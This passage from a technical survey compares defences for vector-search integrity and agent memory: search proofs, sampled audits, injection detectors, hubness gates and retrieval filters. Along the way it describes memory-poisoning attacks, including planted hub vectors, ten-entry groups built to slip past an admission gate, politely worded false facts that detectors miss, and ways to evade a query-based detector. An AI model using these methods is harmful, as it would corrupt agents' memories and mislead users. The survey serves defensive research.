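These proofs show that the agreed search ran on the agreed index, but not that it found the nearest entries. In the five-entry graph, a search run as agreed with ef_search at 2 returns B, and Atlas would produce a valid proof for it. If no link leads to T, every search that misses T also has a valid proof. Avramov and colleagues say that whether the committed index is well built is a separate question.

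In V3DB's own accuracy tests on GIST1M, a set of a million image descriptors, the top 100 results contained the true nearest neighbour for only 42% to 52% of queries, depending on the settings. On the easier SIFT1M, the range was 87% to 96%. A client could check a valid proof for each of these searches, including those that missed the true nearest neighbour.

False entries also pass verification if they were in the store when the provider or owner made the commitment. In agent memory, the owner is the system that writes the entries, so its signature would cover a false memory taken from an email as well as a true one. A commitment does expose an entry that someone secretly adds to the index afterwards.

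V3DB is hard to use with frequent writes because it has to rebuild its index and publish a new commitment after an update. Building the index took between 39 seconds and 3.5 minutes on SIFT1M. An agent that saves something every few minutes would have to batch its writes and search the newest ones separately. The proofs of V3DB and Atlas start from the query's embedding, so they don't show that the provider computed it with the right model.

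### Sampled audits

For a developer who runs the database, the check that takes the least work is to repeat a sample of recent queries with exact search, under the same filters, and compare the two lists of results. These searches can run overnight, and at the timings above, 300 of them through ten million entries would take one to four minutes on a single thread.

If 300 random queries show no incomplete result, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But if 1% of queries come from a group whose searches always fail, the sample has a 5% chance of missing that group entirely. Sampling 300 queries for each language or large customer would avoid this. The audit should use real queries, because searches that use stored texts as queries are often easier. It should also report the share of incomplete results, since average recall can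 hide them.

An audit that finds nothing wrong might itself be faulty, so Loh and Lee tested theirs on data for which the true failure rate should be close to the permitted 1%. It measured 0.95% to 0.97%. When they loosened the safety margin to allow 2% or 5%, it measured about 1.9% and 4.8%. A developer can run a similar test by lowering ef_search on a copy of the index and checking that the reported recall drops.

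Comparing results with those of exact search reveals only index misses. To catch embedding misses, the sample needs some requests whose right entry the developer already knows, such as a dessert request from a test user with a nut allergy. If exact search also leaves out the allergy entry, the developer should check the embedding model or how the agent words its searches.

The table lists which failures each method prevents or detects.

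| Method | Index miss | Embedding miss | Altered result | False entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | Prevents | No | No | No |
| PQR-Search | Prevents, up to the chosen failure probability | No | No | No |
| CTR | Prevents for a set share of queries | No | No | No |
| Adaptive ef_search, VADER | Makes less likely | No | No | No |
| V3DB, Atlas, VIDA | No | No | Detects when the client checks the proof | Only if added after the commitment |
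| TrustANN | Only if the copies' indexes miss different entries | No | Detects while fewer than half the copies of each part are compromised | No |
| Sampled audit | Detects in the sample | Only for requests with a known right entry | Only if the auditor has a separate copy of the store | No |

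## Defences against crafted memories and how well they hold

Exact search returns planted entries as reliably as genuine ones, so keeping planted entries from the model requires other defences. These can act when the agent writes an entry, when the index takes it in, when a search returns it, when the agent uses it, or after an attack has done damage. All of them also catch some genuine entries, and because planted entries are usually rare, even a defence with a low error rate can catch more genuine entries than planted ones. Suppose 100 of an agent's 100,000 entries come from an attacker. A filter that catches 68% of planted entries and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones will flag 68 planted entries and 999 genuine ones.

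### Checking the text of a new entry

Those error rates are for PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to check whether a text contains an injected instruction. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on attacks from MPBench and on harmless texts, and PromptArmor performed best. They also retrained or adapted three of the four for memory poisoning.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught, adapted | Harmless texts flagged, adapted |
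|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 48% | 5% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | – | – |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 61% | 9% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 62% | 3% |

PromptArmor caught 84% of the attacks with telltale wording, such as a command to save something, but 43% of those without it, such as a false fact that fits the agent's saving rule. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap with their emails: PromptArmor caught 85% of those that gave orders and 6% of those that politely stated something false. A detector that looks for commands misses a false message about a colleague's new address because the message contains no command. DataFilter caught no emails of either kind.

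Perplexity filters instead flag text with high perplexity, meaning that a language model predicts it poorly. Some attacks produce strings of mismatched words, which score very high. In Pathak and Sharma's tests, a perplexity filter caught all of these texts but none of the attack texts written as ordinary prose, which scored slightly lower than genuine documents. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with the linked texts they planted in an HNSW index. A perplexity threshold that removed half of the 40 planted texts would also have removed about 512,000 of the two million genuine documents.

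#### AM-Sentry

Torres and colleagues' own defence, AM-Sentry, has a model judge each candidate entry before the agent saves it. The first of its three levels asks only whether the entry would be useful. The second scores four properties from 0 to 1:

- usefulness, u
- reliability, r
- type, t: 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact
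- origin, o: 1 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague's email, 0.5 for a client's, 0.2 for an untrusted sender's and 0 for an unknown source

It then computes

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

and saves the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

The email about a colleague's new address contains contact details, which have a t of 0.1, so V is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 even if the sender is untrusted. With the listed scores, V reaches 0.6 only for instructions from untrusted or unknown sources and for workflows from unknown ones. A false fact has a V of 0 whoever sent it. These low scores help explain why the second level still admitted 70% to 84% of the attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini.

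At the third level, a model scores each entry on a seven-item checklist. One item is whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour, for example by redirecting messages or leaking information, and a score below 0.6 on it means rejection regardless of the other six. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. With three of the four models, this cut the share of attacks that reached memory from nearly all to an average of 15%. With Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the strict format, 77% still reached memory.

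#### Trust scores

Sunil and colleagues give each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model rates the agent's output for safety and relevance, and the system lowers the score when other checks fail, for instance if the text redirects one patient's records to another. The agent saves only high-scoring entries. Scores fall as entries age, and searches skip any entry whose score is below a threshold.

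The results depended almost entirely on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rejected 69 candidates and saved 82, each with a perfect score of 1.0. Of the saved entries, 54 were the attacker's, and the threshold at retrieval would not have removed any of the attacker's entries.

The design has two further problems for an ordinary agent. The scoring compared the agent's answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a deployed agent doesn't have. The memory of an allergy that the user mentioned in March would also lose trust with age as fast as a planted entry.

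### Checking where an entry lands in the index

A hub can carry any text, but its position among the other embeddings is unusual. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, test for this before a new entry enters the index. Their gate keeps a set of M test questions. For each question q_j it stores τ_j, the similarity of the k-th nearest existing entry. The score of a new entry d is

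h(d) = (number of questions with d · q_j > τ_j) / M

The gate scores each new entry by the share of test questions whose top k it would enter. It sets aside any entry whose score reaches a limit, chosen to stop 1% of ordinary documents. With 5,571 questions and k at 10, the limit was 0.0007, or about four questions.

On 100,000 documents about finance and medicine, the gate stopped every planted vector aimed at all questions, and every one aimed at a single topic in the main test. When the attacker had to use text, it stopped an average of 91% of planted entries over five runs, with a low of 79%. The gate also stopped 1.1% of genuine overview passages, which cover a subject broadly, and 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents retrieved for the most questions. In a second collection, made up of general web text, it stopped 94% of natural hubs.

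That last drawback could be serious in a personal store. An entry about where the user lives or what she eats is relevant to many requests, so it may well be a natural hub. Pathak and Sharma suggest using an entry's source to decide these cases. But checking sources alone is worse, because rejecting every document from an untrusted source keeps false alarms at 1% only if 99% of genuine documents come from trusted sources. The gate adds about 0.9 milliseconds to a process that takes 29 milliseconds, most of which goes to computing the embedding.

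#### Separate limits for each topic

A hub aimed at one topic might stay under a limit set for the whole store, so Pathak and Sharma also tried a separate limit for each topic. In their main runs, the per-topic limits caught no more hubs than the single limit with any of five embedding models. Over five repeated runs, the average gain was 1.8 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. The per-topic limits did 6 points worse on planted text, and with MiniLM they also stopped 33% of the genuine overview passages.

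They attribute this to a direction that all embeddings share. Moving an entry closer to the questions on one topic also moves it closer to questions on others, so a hub that is strong in its topic shows up in the global score. Topics that lie apart from the rest should then be an exception, and they found one in a set of COVID research papers with only 50 questions, where a hub could evade both kinds of limit. The gate was also weaker with the E5 model, catching 58% of the topic hubs.

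Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, seem to disagree. Their tool, from a team mostly at Cisco, scans an existing index. It runs thousands of sample queries and combines several signals:

- how far an entry's number of hits lies above the median
- how evenly those hits spread over clusters of unrelated queries
- whether the hits survive small random changes to the queries
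- whether the entry has near-duplicates

An operator then reviews the highest-scoring entries. In one test, 15 harmless hubs filled the short review list, and none of the ten planted topic hubs appeared on it. A scan limited to queries on the target topic found all ten.

The two results are compatible because a review list holds a fixed number of entries, while a gate applies a fixed score limit. Even in the scan of the whole store, the planted hubs almost always outscored ordinary entries, so a score limit would have caught most of them. They were left off the review list only because harmless hubs scored even higher.

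For hubs aimed at all queries, the Cisco tool worked well in collections of about 5,000 items. In the two image collections, each with ten planted hubs, reviewing the top ten items found nine hubs and reviewing the top 20 found all ten. The team also scanned a million clean passages from MS MARCO, where reviewing the top 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 genuine passages. All the passages scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the small collections had scored 13 to 17. These score ranges come from different data, because the team didn't plant any hubs among the million passages. Detection weakened as the planted share grew. In a collection of computer code, the chance that a planted item outscored a genuine one fell from 100% at a planted share of 2% or less to 76% at 10%.

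#### The Black-Hole Attack and linked texts

Li and colleagues, who designed the Black-Hole Attack, tested defences that transform all embeddings to make hubs rarer. Without a defence, planted vectors made up 53% to 77% of the top-ten results on three datasets.

| Method | Places taken by planted vectors | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Centred normalisation | 2–12% | 59–77% |
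| noHub | 1–47% | 5–11% |

Centred normalisation subtracts the average embedding from every vector and rescales the result to length one, which removes the shared direction that makes central vectors close to everything. It stopped most of the attack but lost between a quarter and two fifths of the true neighbours. An agent that stores each fact once would face that loss on every search, even when it is not under attack.

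Their own detector did better. It picks 0.1% of the vectors in each cluster as probes, searches for each probe's nearest neighbours and counts how often each stored vector turns up. It then removes any vector that turns up more than twice as often as the median, which is calculated without the vectors that never turned up. With an HNSW index this takes a few seconds. When the attacker had computed the cluster centres from the stored vectors, the share of search-result places taken by planted vectors fell from 77% to 7% on HotpotQA and to under 2% on the other two datasets, and recall stayed around 95%.

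When the attacker computed the centres from public questions instead, the detector barely worked on HotpotQA, lowering the share from 93% to 92%. The share fell from 81% to 68% on NQ and from 39% to 17% on MS MARCO. The probes are stored documents, so they seldom find planted vectors that lie among the questions. SeCon-RAG, an earlier filter that removes vectors close to cluster centres, had the same weakness, flagging 98.3% of the first kind of planted vector but only 13.5% of the kind based on questions. Using real user queries as probes might catch more of these vectors, but Li and colleagues didn't try it.

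A simpler check against planted vectors is to recompute the embeddings of stored texts and compare them with the stored vectors. The attacker attaches a text to each vector after creating it, so the vector is not the text's real embedding and the comparison would show a mismatch. This wouldn't catch attacks that supply only text, since the system computes those embeddings itself.

Chen and colleagues tried two hubness tests on their linked texts in a store of two million documents. One counted how often each text appeared in nearest-neighbour lists, and the other counted the links leading to it in the HNSW graph. Neither test detected any of the planted texts when its threshold was set to flag about 1% of genuine documents. Each planted text serves only part of one topic, so none is a hub for the whole store.

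#### Ten entries that each pass the gate

In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma designed their ten entries around one known question to get past their own gate. The gate admits each entry because it answers few test questions. For about half of the target questions, an entry with the same embedding as the question passes unchanged. For most of the others, the entry passes after being moved slightly away from the centre of the question embeddings.

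The authors then added two checks on entries that arrive together. One measures how similar the entries are, and the other counts how many test questions they share. The similarity check caught every group of closely similar entries. When the attacker made the entries less similar, they still ranked above the genuine documents, and planted entries that had passed all the checks took an average of 4.5 out of ten places. Making the checks stricter didn't help, even when they stopped 10% of genuine groups. The checks also fail if a store is split across several machines that each examine only their own arrivals, because the attacker can send one entry to each.

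They also prove a limit for any check that sees only the new entries and the test questions:

share of attacks caught − share of genuine uploads flagged ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) between groups of planted entries and groups of genuine ones is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.05, a check that flags 1% of genuine uploads can catch at most 6% of attacks.

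To estimate the distance, the researchers trained a classifier on thousands of groups. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the genuine groups that the researchers had moved to the thinly covered regions where the attack has to place its entries. But it separated the attack perfectly from genuine groups left where they were, including groups on niche topics. The limit therefore depends on the assumption that honest users often write in those thinly covered regions, which nobody has measured for agent memories.

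### Filtering what a search returns

Unlike a gate, a filter at retrieval can use the query. Pathak and Sharma propose a filter that checks how many of a query's results arrived recently and how many different queries have retrieved the same new entries. A genuine upload on a new topic will come up for many people's questions, while the attacker's ten entries come up for almost nothing but their target. In a test with 300 attacked questions and 300 genuine new uploads, the filter caught every attack with 1% false alarms.

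This may not carry over to a personal store. A user who describes her kitchen renovation in several messages and asks about it once the next day also creates a group of new entries that only one query retrieves.

Other filters compare the results with one another. TrustRAG sorts the top ten into two clusters and discards the denser one, because planted entries tend to resemble each other. Against the Black-Hole Attack, it flagged 74% of the planted vectors, or 58% when the attacker used public questions. But the planted vectors had left room for only one to three genuine documents in the top ten.

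RAGDefender, another clustering filter, did badly against the linked texts. When one of the five results was planted, the filter removed that text 21% to 24% of the time and removed 61% to 63% of the genuine documents. When none was planted, it removed 79% of the genuine documents.

Chen and colleagues also tried two changes to the search. Having a model reword the user's question lowered retrieval success by about one percentage point and left attack success unchanged at 34.5%. The planted texts cover a whole topic, so a reworded question still finds some of them. Reranking fetches 50 candidates, scores them with a second relevance model and keeps the best five. This lowered attack success by 3 to 5 points, to between 27% and 38% depending on the size of the store. Planted texts can still rank highly because they are relevant to the question.

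AM-Sentry's second part also filters memories at this stage. A model reads each retrieved memory and drops it if it isn't directly relevant to the request, contains instructions that don't come from a trusted source, contains claims from an untrusted source that the system can't verify, or contradicts trusted information. Combined with the strictest writing policy, this filter cut the share of attacks that changed the assistant's behaviour from about 60% to under 12% on average. With Llama, the share fell to 20%.

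The defences seemed to interfere little with the use of genuine memories. Torres and colleagues asked the assistants to recall facts and do tasks from a simulated working week. With the memory system A-Mem, the score for matching a reference answer fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the strictest policy or the filter, depending on the model. But the filter could remove memories that are only indirectly relevant to a request. For example, a judge that applies "directly relevant" literally would discard the memory of a user's nut allergy when the user asks for a dessert.

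### Limiting what an entry can do

If a false entry gets through, the harm depends on which of the agent's decisions it can affect. In AM-Sentry's second level, a model guesses where an entry came from, though the program could record which tool delivered the text. Dash and colleagues recommend keeping such a record for every entry, so that the system can rank entries from untrusted sources lower or set them aside. They also suggest checking stored entries against the agent's permissions, such as which addresses it may contact. They didn't test either idea.

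With such records, a developer could limit an entry's authority by its origin. An address that arrived in an email could appear in an answer, but the agent would ask the user before sending anything to it. The rule doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so harmless-sounding wording doesn't help the attacker. However, the origin labels must survive when the system rewrites entries. If it merges a user's statement with a claim from a web page, the merged entry should carry the web page's label. If the agent follows a planted entry, the record of that session should carry the planted entry's label, because otherwise the false claim comes back as the agent's own experience. The rule also does little about false facts that can cause harm without any action that needs permission, such as a wrong entry about who has the allergy.

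Another approach is to answer from each retrieved text separately and combine the answers, so that a few planted texts can't determine the final answer. Pathak and Sharma point out that this works only while planted texts are a minority of the results, so it can't stop attacks that fill all the results with planted texts.

#### Linking lessons to their evidence

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) let the agent check memory entries itself. Their system, WikiTrace, stores short lessons from past tasks. Each lesson links to a summary of why the task succeeded or failed and to the complete record of the task. They prompt the agent to follow these links when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed task or conflicts with another lesson, and again whenever an action fails.

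The team first examined 355 cases in which an agent failed with memory on a task it had solved three times without it. In 52% of them the agent had followed a misleading memory item, and in 20% the item itself was wrong. On eight sets of tasks, agents with WikiTrace scored 90.2 on average, against 87.0 for agents that got the same lessons without the links and 79.5 for agents without memory. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the failure rate was 4.5% with links and 6.5% without them. When the agent reran these tasks without memory, it failed 9.7% of them, so part of any such failure rate is due to chance. Links cut the failures that the team traced to wrong or misapplied lessons from 26 to 13.

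These were the agent's own mistakes, which the original record often contradicts. A link wouldn't expose a false claim that was already in the source, such as an attacker's email about a colleague's new address, but it would show that the claim came from an outsider. If the memory were a false record of a past success, the agent would have no reason to check the source, since the record doesn't come from a failed task and may not conflict with anything.

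### Cleaning up afterwards

Deleting a bad entry may not undo its effects. The agent may have saved copies of it, as in the MemoryDojo experiments, and in a system that overwrites old facts, a planted claim may have replaced a genuine entry. A full repair would require finding every entry derived from the bad one, rebuilding each from its remaining sources, restoring what the bad entry replaced and listing the actions the agent took because of it.

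Repairing memory after an attack requires records from before it. WikiTrace has some of them because it keeps every original record unchanged and never edits or deletes a lesson. It also stores links that a program could follow in reverse to list all the lessons from one bad source. Lee and colleagues built the links to let agents check lessons, and they didn't test repair. Some effects can't be reversed, such as an email the agent has already sent.

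Recomputing every embedding with a new model removes planted vectors, as Li and colleagues note, though they consider it too expensive to do often in a large database. A personal store of 5,000 entries would take a little over two minutes at the 26 milliseconds per document that Pathak and Sharma measured on a laptop. The attached texts would stay in the store, but most would lose their advantage in retrieval.

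### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used a fixed set of attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. An attacker who knows how the defence works can look for a way around it.

| Defence | Did the attacker adapt to it in the tests? |
|---|---|
| Prompt-injection detectors | No |
| AM-Sentry | No |
| Trust scores | No |
| Admission gate | Yes. Single hubs mostly failed, and groups of ten entries got through |
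| Checks on entries that arrive together | Yes. The attacker kept almost half of the places |
| Cisco's detector | No |
| Probe-based removal, SeCon-RAG | No, but vectors based on public questions mostly got past them |
| Hubness tests, RAGDefender, query rewording and reranking against linked texts | No, but most of the attack survived them |
| Detector based on recent queries | No |
| WikiTrace | Not tested on planted entries |

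The gate's result against single hubs is the strongest in the table. Pathak and Sharma let the attacker make a hub harder to detect, but with less reach, by penalising it for matching questions outside its topic. When the penalty still let the hub reach 25% of the questions on its topic, the gate caught 92.5% of the attempts. At a higher penalty, the gate caught only about 35%, but the hub reached just 7% of those questions. An attacker with a single entry therefore gains little by making it harder to detect. The ten-entry attack succeeds because it targets one question rather than many.

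Pathak and Sharma list four ways around their detector, which is based on recent queries, but test none of them. An attacker could target popular questions and accept fewer places among the retrieved entries, spread the entries over several questions, add them slowly enough that they no longer count as recent, or send fake queries so that the entries appear to be in demand.
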